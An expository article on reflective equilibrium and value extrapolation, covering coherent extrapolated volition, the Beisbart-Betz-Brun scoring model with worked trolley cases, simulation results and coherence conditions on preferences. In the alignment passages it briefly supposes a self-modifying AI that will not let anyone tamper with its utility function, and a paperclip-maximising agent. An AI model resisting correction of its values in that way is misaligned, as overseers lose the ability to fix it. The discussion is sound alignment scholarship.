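# Formal models of reflective equilibrium and value extrapolation in artificial agents

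## What are reflective equilibrium and value extrapolation, and what would a formal model have to specify?

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her judgments and the principles meant to systematise them to fit each other, and neither needs further change. Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or population would value under better conditions, such as having more knowledge or more time to think. Philosophers developed reflective equilibrium as a method for logic and ethics, and extrapolation mainly as an account of what is good for a person. AI researchers later borrowed both because a machine that acts on human values needs some account of which values those are, and people's stated wishes are often ill-informed, confused or in conflict with one another.

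### Reflective equilibrium

Suppose Maria believes that people should always keep their promises. On the way to a lunch she has promised to attend, she finds an injured cyclist, waits with him for the ambulance and misses the lunch. She is sure she acted rightly, but her principle implies that she did not, so she adds an exception for when someone is in urgent need. She has also been cancelling dinners with a dull colleague on invented excuses, and had seen no harm in it. The amended principle implies that this was wrong, since nobody was in urgent need. This time she keeps the principle and drops the judgment. Once her principle and her judgments no longer clash and she sees no further reason to change either, she is in reflective equilibrium about promises.

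The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this back-and-forth for logic in 1954, with rules of inference in place of Maria's principle and verdicts on particular arguments in place of her judgments. A logician may amend a rule that licenses an absurd argument, or give up an argument that conflicts with a rule they are surer of. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) recounts that John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The method has since become standard in ethics.

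Rawls admitted only "considered" judgments into reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists his conditions for them: the person must be able to reach the right decision (for example, by being reasonably well informed), must be in a fit state to do so (not frightened or upset), and must have no stake in the result. Rawls also allowed her to discard judgments she makes with hesitation. The remaining judgments can still be revised.

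Rawls drew the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium, and Norman Daniels did most to develop it. In a narrow equilibrium, the person matches principles to her initial judgments and makes only small repairs. A wide equilibrium requires her to also consider rival principles, with the arguments for and against them, and to make her judgments and principles fit her background theories about people and society. Maria would have to ask what promises are for, what psychologists know about trust, and whether a utilitarian could do without a rule on promises. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish examining all the rival principles and arguments.

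Wide equilibrium can also be circular, so Daniels added an independence constraint. If Maria believes that trust collapses when people break promises only because promise-breaking already strikes her as wrong, her theory of trust gives the principle against breaking promises no more support than that judgment already did.

### Ideal advisors and coherent extrapolated volition

A person with coherent attitudes can still want to drink a glass of bleach because she believes it is water. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author, uses this example to show why many philosophers refuse to equate what is good for someone with what she actually desires. Appealing to what she would desire if fully informed also fails. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the starting time, but her fully informed counterpart already knows it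 and has no desire to look it up. Several philosophers have therefore proposed ideal-advisor theories, which hold that something is good for a person if an improved version of her would advise her, as she actually is, to pursue it.

The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, who tied a man's future good to what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Rawls defined a person's good as the plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) places Richard Brandt, David Lewis and Michael Smith in the same family. Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory is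 related and easily confused with these views, but it concerns how an impartial, fully informed observer would react, whereas an ideal advisor is a better-placed version of you, advising you. Philosophers dispute whether any single improved self could give that advice.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI based on a similar idea. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, but says his volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. A powerful AI would act on what people would want under better conditions, to the extent that those wants agree. Yudkowsky summarized the conditions in a sentence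 he called poetic, then explained it phrase by phrase.

The case of Fred and the diamond illustrates "knew more." "Thought faster" also covers thinking better: a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a device made of three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers meta-preferences, which are wishes about one's own wishes. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. In fact, he simply hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how people influence one another, because imagining a person making every decision alone in a padded cell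 would poorly predict who she would become.

The next phrases govern what the AI does with the results. "Where the extrapolation converges" means that the AI leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. "Where our wishes cohere" restricts the AI to acting on wishes that support one another across people. Yudkowsky measures this support by strength and clarity as well as by headcount. In a clarification reproduced on LessWrong's CEV page, he adds that "coherent" specifies which parts of people's extrapolated wishes the builder should act on, and does not guarantee that anyone's wishes will be coherent.

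The remaining two phrases are the strangest from a formal point of view. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI first determines which of Fred's desires Fred would want counted, and only then what follows from them. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure used mainly to find out which procedure people would want in its place. He concedes that the programmers still have to define this first procedure well enough to run it.

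Nick Bostrom calls this kind of strategy indirect normativity. The designers give the AI a procedure for determining the right values instead of a list of them. Yudkowsky argues against lists on the grounds that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so even ten commandments that worked perfectly would leave the AI free to trample on everything they omit. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, adds that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own ideals, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to specify which kinds of moral change count as progress, such as changes of mind that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. The page advises against CEV as the target for a first attempt, partly because even a phrase like "know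 more" seems complicated and value-laden.

### How extrapolation can contain equilibrium

Equilibrium is a fit among attitudes that an agent brings about by revising its own. Extrapolation yields a counterfactual claim about what attitudes the agent would have after certain improvements. That claim can be true even if the agent never changes. Fred may go on asking for box A while someone else works out that he would want B. Either process can also succeed without the other. The bleach-drinker's values may fit together perfectly, and correcting Fred's choice takes one fact and no weighing of principles. Brandt sharply separated the two. He complained that reflective equilibrium seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", yet his own theory was one of the full-information accounts of value.

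But for harder questions than Fred's, an extrapolation has to include an account of how the improved person would think, and reflective equilibrium is an obvious candidate. Muehlhauser and Helm use it this way in their example of Mary, who desires cake and wishes she did not. In their proposal, her particular preferences, like the one for cake, inform her policies about which preferences to have, and the policies inform the preferences in turn, until the two agree. Her extrapolated values are the ones she would hold at that point.

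A little notation makes the nesting plain. Let *s* be the agent's present attitudes, let *g* be the improvement in its information and circumstances, and let *f* be one round of revision. An equilibrium is a state *s\** for which

*f*(*s\**) = *s\**.

Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point because the procedure leaves it unchanged. For example, if you repeatedly press the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles near 0.739 and further presses don't change it. (Rawls uses "provisional fixed points" differently, for convictions that a person holds steady for the time being.) The extrapolated values are those in the state that repeated use of *f* reaches when it starts from *g*(*s*) instead of *s*, if it settles at all. The last two phrases of CEV complicate this because they make *f* depend on *s*, so the way the agent revises its values is also subject to revision.

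### Five things to specify

The first comment on crazy88's essay uses a chess analogy to explain why such definitions need more work. A programmer can't build a chess program from the instruction to make good moves, even if a good move is defined as a wise and well-informed one that nobody will later regret. If she is told which board positions count as won, she can define perfect play in terms of a search through all continuations. No computer can complete that search, but she now knows what her program should approximate.

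Most accounts of reflective equilibrium are still vague. Brun and colleagues argue that many debates about the method have remained inconclusive because the participants relied on vague descriptions of it. They also report Beisbart and Brun's worry that defenders can adjust the method differently to meet each objection. Even Michael Schmidt's careful minimal definition, which they summarise, leaves much open. In it, the agent starts from its current beliefs and the theories it considers relevant, and is ready to revise any of them. It takes a wide range of considerations into account, considers the system as a whole, and then picks the most plausible system that its time and resources allow. A programmer implementing this definition would still need to know what "most plausible" means.

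A model must first specify what the agent revises. This might be the sentences it accepts, as in the model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun, or its degrees of belief, or its preferences. Economists usually represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because onions would need a higher number than themselves. A modeller who begins with a utility function therefore assumes, before any reflection starts, that the agent has no such conflicts. The modeller must also choose which inputs to admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality. Rawls's filter, which excludes hesitant judgments,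 would remove this pull, even though reflection might have strengthened it.

A formal model must also specify a standard of coherence. Consistency alone is too weak, since someone with two unrelated opinions and no principles is consistent. Maria wanted her principle to imply her judgments and to cover cases she had not considered. A wide equilibrium also needs a measure of support from background theories and a way to discount circular support.

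The revision rule determines which attitudes to revise when they conflict. Maria changed her principle after the accident and her judgment after the dinners. A reader probably finds both changes sensible, but a machine could not learn from the story why she revised the principle in one case and the judgment in the other. Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial commitments should have. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows a person to discard them wholesale, as a convert to Marx or Nietzsche might. Defining the final state does not supply a revision rule. Finnur Dellsén's probabilistic model describes what it is to be in equilibrium but, as Brun and colleagues point out, does not specify how to get there.

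A process also needs a stopping condition. The natural one is to stop when nothing changes, but a procedure may have many fixed points, have none, or cycle among several states forever. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* counts reflective equilibrium among the processes whose convergence criteria are self-referential. Even when the process settles, the agent judges whether it has finished by the standards it has just been revising, so a reflection that went wrong early could pass its own test. Yudkowsky also wanted a stopping condition for failure. If an AI found humanity's volition too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted it to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

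The fifth requirement is a reason to treat the output as authoritative, which a model could lack even if it met the other four. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone can call a process "volition-extrapolating", even one that models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The Alignment Forum's *Normative extrapolated volition* bases the authority on meaning, on the view that asking what is right just is asking what the extrapolation of our present minds would yield. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an inquiry is of the normal kind if its own endpoint constitutes the truth it seeks. For crazy88 and the co-author, CEV is a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is valuable for someone, and need not define value. This view can tolerate occasional errors, but it presupposes some other account of value by which to identify them.

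Coherence alone does not justify the result of reflective equilibrium. Someone firmly convinced that random killing is a duty could keep that belief in a well-ordered equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that a conscientious search does not guarantee a justified result. Arbital offers a practical reason to accept the result. People with rival values might agree on a procedure before they know its outcome, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiment decide. That agreement gives them a motive to accept the outcome, but whether it gives them a reason to believe it depends on the procedure, as it does with experiments.

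### Three roles for an artificial agent

An artificial agent might use reflective equilibrium itself, adjusting its own judgments and principles as Maria does. Agents in computer simulations of the method do this. They need no goals beyond this task, and they produce a set of views that people can inspect and reject.

The AI might instead compute the extrapolated values of humans. The comment on crazy88's essay sketches the steps. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions, then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes. It replaces her beliefs with its own better ones and runs the model again, and now predicts that she will choose the water. In this role, the AI's own moral opinions should make no difference, and accuracy about people matters most.

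Alternatively, reflection might settle the values that the AI itself acts on. Most of the risk then lies in the values it starts with. Yudkowsky observes that a self-modifying agent that maximises a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function, and that designers therefore need a function that people can correct and that still survives the agent's changes to itself. Stability alone would not be enough. The Alignment Forum page describes an AI that wants only paperclips. This agent has made no error of reasoning and no moral argument would move it, so it could reflect indefinitely and still endorse paperclips.

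CEV combines the last two roles, since the AI computes what people would want and then adopts the result as its own goal. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore ask both whether anyone can extract a coherent set of values from a human brain and whether a machine would keep those values while improving itself. An AI could predict human reflection very well and still lose those values as it improved itself.

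## Can the search for reflective equilibrium be written as an algorithm?

The search can be written as an algorithm for small topics. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the back-and-forth between judgments and principles into rules that a computer can follow. They supply four of the five things a formal model has to specify, leaving out a reason to treat the result as authoritative. Their procedure always terminates, but its result depends heavily on three weights that the modeller has to choose.

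### Commitments and theories

The modeller first represents a topic as a finite pool of sentences that includes the negation of each one. Beisbart and colleagues use the example of trolley cases, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley only by letting or making one other person die. The pool might include the general claim that people must always save as many lives as possible, and the particular claim that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The modeller also lists the valid arguments that connect these sentences. The pool and the list stay fixed during a run.

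An agent's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. She can accept a sentence, accept its negation or take no position, so a pool of *n* sentences and their negations allows 3*ⁿ* different sets of commitments. This rules out accepting a sentence together with its negation, but her commitments can still contradict one another in less obvious ways. For example, she might accept that saving the most lives is always obligatory, that nobody can save both the one person and the group, and that it is sometimes wrong to sacrifice the one person.

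Her theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, called its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, including a verdict on a single case. Unlike her commitments, her theory must be consistent with every argument on the list. Her commitments and theory together form her state, and the model gives each possible state a score.

### How the model scores a state

The score combines three standards. Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The model goes through the pool and adds up a penalty *D*. It adds 1 wherever the theory contradicts a commitment, 1 wherever the agent has a commitment on which the theory is silent, and 0.3 wherever the theory implies something on which she has taken no position. This last penalty gives her a reason to accept the consequences of her own theory. With *n* again as the number of sentences, leaving out negations, account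 is

*A* = *G*(*D*/*n*), where *G*(*x*) = 1 − *x*².

Faithfulness compares her commitments with the ones she started with. Every initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed adds 1 to a second penalty, *D*₀, while new commitments cost nothing:

*F* = *G*(*D*₀/*n*).

The comparison is always with the agent's initial commitments, so she cannot avoid the penalty for moving away from them by making many small revisions. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for including this standard. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and an agent who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject.

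Systematicity depends only on the theory. If it has *p* principles and implies *q* sentences, counting the principles themselves, then

*S* = *G*((*p* − 1)/*q*).

A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1, and one that needs many principles to imply a few sentences scores poorly. The empty theory scores 0 by stipulation.

The achievement function is the weighted sum of the three:

*Z* = *αA* + *σS* + *φF*.

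The weights *α* (for account), *σ* (for systematicity) and *φ* (for faithfulness) are non-negative and add up to 1. The square in *G* penalizes large departures disproportionately more than small ones. In a pool of ten sentences, the first contradiction between theory and commitments lowers account by 0.01, and the sixth lowers it by a further 0.11.

### How the agent revises

The agent starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She first holds the commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest *Z*. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the theory, so this step balances only account and systematicity. Then she holds the new theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest *Z*, which balances account and faithfulness. When candidates tie for the highest *Z*, she keeps her current choice if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She repeats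 the two steps until a full round changes nothing.

Maria's story included no rule for choosing between her principle and her judgment, but an agent in the model makes whichever change scores best at each step.

Every run ends at a fixed point. No step can lower *Z*, because the agent can always keep what she has. She also keeps it when there is a tie, so every change raises *Z*. She can therefore never return to a state she has left, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states.

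The fixed point may not be the best state available. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare the states to squares on a chessboard, with theories along one side and sets of commitments along the other. At each step the agent can consider only the squares in her current row or only those in her current column. She stays where she is if all of those squares are worse, even if there is a better one elsewhere on the board.

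### A trolley case worked by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to check with a pencil. It has four sentences, which he labels s1 to s4:

- Judge (s1): a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- Switch (s2): a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
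- Bridge (s3): a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- No Killing (s4): a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

No Killing implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. The agent initially accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge. Her weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

She first looks for a theory. No Killing implies two of her three judgments, contradicts the third, and is itself a sentence she has not yet accepted. The penalty is 1.3 out of 4, which gives an account score of 0.894 and a *Z* of 0.942. Her best alternative is to make all three judgments into principles. These fit her commitments almost perfectly, but three principles that imply only four sentences (the fourth is the negation of No Killing) have a systematicity of 0.75. Their *Z* is lower, at 0.909, so she adopts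 No Killing.

Next she revises her commitments. If she accepts No Killing and rejects Switch, her commitments match the theory exactly and she loses only a little faithfulness, so *Z* rises to 0.994. Keeping Switch as well as No Killing would give a *Z* of 0.966, so she gives up Switch. The next round changes nothing, and the run ends.

Suppose she cares more about her starting point, with weights of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. She still adopts No Killing as her theory, but this time she does better by keeping Switch. The table compares the two outcomes with the state in which she treats each of her judgments as its own principle and also accepts what they jointly imply.

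| State | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* with 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | *Z* with 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt No Killing, reject Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Adopt No Killing, keep Switch | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| Make each judgment a principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

The penalty is *φ*/16 for rejecting Switch and *α*/16 for keeping it, so she rejects it exactly when she gives account more weight than faithfulness. Making each judgment a principle carries a penalty of *σ*/4, so it is the best option only if she gives systematicity less than a quarter of the weight of each of the other two standards.

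With the second set of weights, the highest-scoring state is inconsistent. In it, the agent believes that nobody may kill one person to save five, and also that the bystander may divert the trolley. Her three original judgments were consistent, so reflection has introduced the contradiction. This can happen because a contradiction lowers the achievement function's score just as other imperfections do, and improvements elsewhere can outweigh it.

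Beisbart and colleagues therefore add consistency as a separate condition. They count a state as a reflective equilibrium only if it is a global optimum and its commitments and theory are jointly consistent. In a full equilibrium state, the commitments must also be exactly what the theory implies. With the first weights, the trolley agent reaches a full equilibrium state. With the second, she reaches a fixed point, but no equilibrium exists because the only global optimum is inconsistent. The revision rules do not steer her towards a consistent state.

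### When revision takes several rounds

Freivogel's agent settles after one round, but in one example from Beisbart and colleagues, a later round undoes part of an earlier choice. The pool has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgments, *a* to *e*. P implies *a*, *b* and *c* and rules out *d*, while Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *b*. The agent starts with all five judgments and neither principle. It gives account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

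She first adopts a theory made up of Q and *a*. P and *e* would have scored the same, and the program chooses between the two theories at random. She then brings her commitments into line with the theory by rejecting *b*. In the second round she removes *a* from the theory, and then from her commitments as well. *Z* rises from 0.970 to 0.987, 0.991 and 0.992.

In the first round, removing *a* from the theory would have raised the weighted systematicity score by the same 0.011 but lowered account by 0.030, because the theory already clashed with *b* and the squaring makes each further misfit reduce account by more. Once the agent has given up *b*, removing *a* lowers account by only 0.007, so the simpler theory scores higher.

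The agent ends in a full equilibrium state, but she gives up *a* for a strange reason. She drops it because it doesn't follow from Q, her one remaining principle, even though nothing she believes counts against it. Beisbart and colleagues regard it as typical that a global optimum omits initial commitments with few connections to the others, and they consider the results plausible. A person who was sure of *a* might reasonably conclude that her theory was incomplete.

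### How often do runs reach equilibrium?

Beisbart and colleagues ran two larger tests. In the first, they started 500 agents from random commitments about the same seven sentences, with the weights unchanged. They found that 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibrium states, or about 71% of all runs. In the second, they returned to their original starting points and varied the weights at random 500 times. They found that 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full equilibrium states, or about 57% of all runs.

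Freivogel and Cacean tested the model much more widely, using 576,000 set-ups in all. They randomly generated 200 sets of arguments, for pools of six to nine sentences plus negations, and combined them with random starting commitments and 36 sets of weights. They also compared the original model with three variants. In one, they replaced 1 − *x*² with 1 − *x*, because they found no argument for the square. In another, they kept the square but let the agent change her attitude to only one sentence per step. The third combined both changes.

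Under these conditions the original model did less well. Freivogel and Cacean found that 76% of its fixed points were global optima, and that an agent could reach only 49% of the global optima from its starting point. Full equilibrium states made up 9.3% of the fixed points and 11.5% of the global optima. In 62% of the set-ups, more than one global optimum existed, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would often have had to choose between equally good results.

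The gap between 71% and 9% is partly due to what each test averaged over. Beisbart and colleagues used a single set of arguments and weights that suited it. Freivogel and Cacean included many weightings that favour faithfulness, under which full equilibrium is unlikely. Their percentage also counts set-ups with many fixed points many times. For some combinations of weights, Freivogel and Cacean report acceptable rates of full equilibrium. In the original model, global optima are most often full equilibria when account has a very large weight. But runs tend to find a global optimum more often when account has a small weight and systematicity a large one. Choosing weights that make global optima more likely to be full equilibria may therefore make those optima harder to find.

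About 74% of the original model's global optima had consistent commitments. When the initial commitments were consistent, about 5% of the optima had inconsistent ones, as with Freivogel's agent under the second set of weights. When the initial commitments were inconsistent, half of the optima had inconsistent commitments too.

Replacing the square with a linear function makes the effect of the weights much sharper. An appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that every global optimum is a full equilibrium state if account weighs more than faithfulness, and that no global optimum gives up any initial commitment if faithfulness weighs more. Without the square, the penalty in every clash between the theory and an initial commitment is *φ*/*n* for giving up the commitment or *α*/*n* for accepting the misfit, so the agent settles every clash the same way. With the square,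 the penalty for each misfit depends on how many others there are, and the change from one pattern to the other is gradual. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that none of the four versions is best overall and that the choice must depend on the application.

How much these failures matter depends on what justifies a belief. Beisbart and colleagues mostly treat their revision rules as a means of reaching high-scoring states. On that view, a machine that could search every state at once might lose nothing by skipping the step-by-step revision. A proceduralist would say that following the right rules justifies the result, whatever its score. An agent stuck below the optimum would then have done nothing wrong, while a machine that jumped straight to the optimum would have skipped the process that justifies the result. Beisbart and colleagues note that writers on reflective equilibrium have paid little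 attention to the choice between these views. Catherine Elgin looks for a position between the two.

### Other formalisations

Earlier attempts to formalise the method include those of Folke Tersman (1993), Paul Thagard (2000) and Levent Yilmaz and colleagues (2017), who proposed a reflective-equilibrium model for computational ethical decision-making. According to Beisbart and colleagues, all three concentrate on defining coherence and do not separate an agent's commitments from her theory. In the trolley example, No Killing would then be one more claim that has to cohere with the other three. The agent could assess how coherent the whole set is, but not whether a few principles account for the rest, which is what Goodman and Rawls wanted to know. Dellsén's probabilistic model has no revision procedure.

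*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a different procedure. Agents in the Beisbart model know every sentence from the outset, but here an agent starts with a rule for classifying cases and meets the cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks up a new counterexample. A string of yes-or-no answers describes each case's features, and the agent also has intuitions about cases.

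Suppose an agent's rule is to maximise average well-being, and someone argues that eugenics would do so. If her intuition is that eugenics is wrong, she can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the rule, or change how closely a case has to match the rule before the rule applies. All four moves are legitimate, so two agents who start with the same rule and consider the same cases can diverge at the first conflict. In the Beisbart model, as Freivogel points out, such path dependence comes only from the random choice between tied options.

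Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that one might see their model as a limiting case of the Beisbart model in which account stays at its maximum throughout, though they warn against ranking the two, because they represent different kinds of inquiry. Both fit Goodman's description of mutual adjustment between rules and particular judgments. His description therefore doesn't pick out a single algorithm, and a programmer who wanted to implement "the" method would have to decide, among other things, whether the agent sees all the cases at once. (Baumgaertner and Lassiter also find that agents who each reach equilibrium seldom reach the same one.)

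### Is the method too conservative?

Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium leaves people roughly where they started. Freivogel traces this complaint from Peter Singer in 1974 through Brandt to several recent authors. Brandt's remark about re-shuffled prejudices is a version of it.

Beisbart and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the weights, and that much of the debate was premature because nobody had specified them. There is good evidence that the weights matter. Whether the trolley agent keeps Switch depends on whether faithfulness outweighs account. Across their simulations, Freivogel and Cacean found that lowering the weight on faithfulness moved the best commitments further from the initial ones. If anything, the agent who gave up *a* for a simpler theory was not conservative enough.

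Freivogel and Cacean consider a version of the charge that they call "garbage in, garbage out", on which inconsistent initial commitments lead to inconsistent final ones. They find that half of the optima from inconsistent starting points stay inconsistent. This seems to support the charge, but the figure averages over many weightings, including those that give faithfulness more weight than account. In the linear versions, where the effect is sharpest, contradictions always survive in the optimum when faithfulness has more weight than account, and never when it has less.

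The reply about weights doesn't work, however, for an agent whose prejudices are already well organised. Suppose a single principle in the pool implies everything she believes at the start. If she adopts that principle and accepts all its implications, she scores 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness, so *Z* is 1 whatever the weights are. As long as faithfulness has any weight, any state in which she gives up an initial commitment scores lower. In one of the Beisbart paper's examples, the agent starts with three judgments that all follow from one principle, and at the optimum she keeps all three and adds the principle and its other consequences. The formulas don't depend on what the sentences are about, so she would do the same if the three judgments were vile.

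Freivogel and Cacean excluded setting the weight on faithfulness to zero because any single principle, together with its consequences, would then count as a global optimum. A principle unrelated to the agent's original views would score as well as one that explains all of them.

Outside information could dislodge a coherent prejudice. The Beisbart model represents narrow equilibrium, but its creators suggest two ways to widen it. The modeller can include arguments that are valid only given some background theory, or can add a fixed theory that the agent may not contradict. For example, if the agent's principle rests on a false belief about psychology, a fixed psychological theory could make the principle inadmissible. This answers Brandt to the extent that the background theories are correct and relevant to the question. It also shifts much of the reasoning from the agent to whoever writes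 the list of arguments.

### Who chooses the weights?

The weights can determine the answer to a moral question, so it matters where they come from. Making them equal is still a choice that can affect the answer. In the trolley example, equal weights produce an exact tie between keeping Switch and rejecting it, so the program selects at random whether the bystander may divert the trolley.

Beisbart and colleagues argue that the model did not create this problem. Anyone who adjusts principles and judgments to each other has to trade fit against simplicity, and both against staying close to the starting point, but informal accounts of the method mostly omit these trade-offs. They list several views of how to set the weights: the method itself might fix a narrow range, the weights might vary with the topic, or each agent might choose her own. The last view would let the model describe more of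 the ways in which people actually change their minds, but they admit that the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

They also suggest calibrating the weights by looking for values that produce the results defenders of the method have come to expect. Freivogel similarly searched for a weighting that reliably led to full equilibrium states, and settled on 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. This suited his purpose, which was to find out whether agents still disagree when the method works as well as it can. It would be a weak argument that these weights are the right ones, because he selected them for reaching full equilibrium. Calibrating against plausible moral verdicts has a different problem. If a modeller tunes an artificial adviser until it condemns pushing the man off the bridge, its condemnation adds nothing to the case against pushing him.

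A better defence is that many conclusions don't require exact weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights yield the same global optima, then so does every mixture of them. A modeller can therefore show that a result holds throughout a region of possible weights by testing only its corners. In the trolley example, rejecting Switch is best whenever faithfulness weighs less than account and less than four times as much as systematicity. People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the verdict if all their weightings lie inside that region. If their weightings fall on both sides of its boundary, they have a real disagreement, which the model has located.

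Besides the weights, someone has to pick the exponent of 2 in *G* and the penalty of 0.3 for implications that the agent has not accepted. The exponent affects which theory she adopts, as the five-judgment example showed, and the penalty can affect it too. A thorough test of robustness would have to vary both as well as the weights.

### What the modeller still has to supply

Most readers of the trolley example will think that diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, and they will look for a principle that explains the difference, perhaps one that distinguishes intended deaths from side effects. The agent's pool contains no such principle, and she cannot invent one, so she has to give up Switch, contradict herself or settle for a list of separate judgments. Much of moral philosophy consists of thinking up such principles, and the model starts only after someone has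 done this.

The modeller also has to supply the inferences. Whether No Killing rules out diverting the trolley depends on whether diverting it counts as killing. Philosophers dispute this, but the modeller settles it before the agent starts. Beisbart and colleagues mention that a modeller could admit inductive arguments alongside deductive ones, but someone would still have to decide which inductive arguments are good.

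The scores come from counting sentences, so they also depend on how the modeller divides up the topic. A modeller who writes three sentences about the switch case instead of one gives that case more influence over the result. All commitments also count equally, so the agent gives up a lifelong conviction as readily as a passing hunch. Beisbart and colleagues say that they left out differences in strength to keep the model simple and that adding them would be straightforward. A flaw that is harder to repair is that their measure of systematicity gives a perfect 1 to a principle that implies nothing except itself, the same score as a principle that settles every question in the pool. Freivogel and Cacean examined several replacement measures against six criteria, and none met all of them.

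Finally, the search becomes unmanageable as the pool of sentences grows. At each revision the agent compares every possible set of commitments or every possible theory. The four sentences of the trolley example give 81 possible sets of commitments. Tanja Rechnitzer's fuller reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, and Freivogel and Cacean estimate that the agent would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets each time it revised its commitments.

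The versions in which the agent changes her attitude to one sentence at a time avoid this and are closer to what people do, but they stop short of a global optimum more often. In the quadratic versions, only 33% of their fixed points were global optima, compared with 76% for the exhaustive search, and the share fell as the pool of sentences grew. Freivogel and Cacean suspect this is partly due to arguments with two premises, where the agent would have to change two attitudes together to see any benefit. The linear version of the one-sentence search did as well as the exhaustive versions when systematicity outweighed account. But they tested pools of at most nine sentences and their negations, and they decline to extrapolate to pools the size of a real debate.

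## What must a set of values satisfy to count as coherent?

Beisbart and colleagues had to add consistency to their model as a separate condition, because an agent could otherwise reach her highest score while contradicting herself. Decision theorists usually require much more. They describe an agent's values as preferences and impose conditions strong enough that a single utility function can represent them all. Philosophers dispute the stronger of these conditions, and an agent could satisfy them all and still want terrible things.

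### Consistency and equivalent descriptions

The weakest requirement forbids contradictory preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee and also coffee to tea. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rules these out by defining strict preference in terms of the relation "at least as preferred as", written ≿. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, so she can't strictly prefer each to the other.

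A stronger requirement is that the values be consistent given the inferences the agent knows. The trolley agent fails it when she accepts No Killing and keeps Switch. How strict this requirement is depends on which inferences an agent can draw.

An agent should also judge an option the same way however it is described. A patient who accepts an operation described as having a 90% survival rate should not refuse it when told that it has a 10% death rate. The hard part is deciding which descriptions are equivalent. Gustafsson discusses an example of John Broome's, in which a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. But the man may think it cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and harmless when the alternative is Rome. If "at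 home, as a coward" and "at home" are different outcomes, his preferences are not circular.

If people could freely draw such distinctions between outcomes, nobody's choices would count as incoherent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. His rule seems sensible, but it makes a formal test depend on a judgment about what is reasonable to care about.

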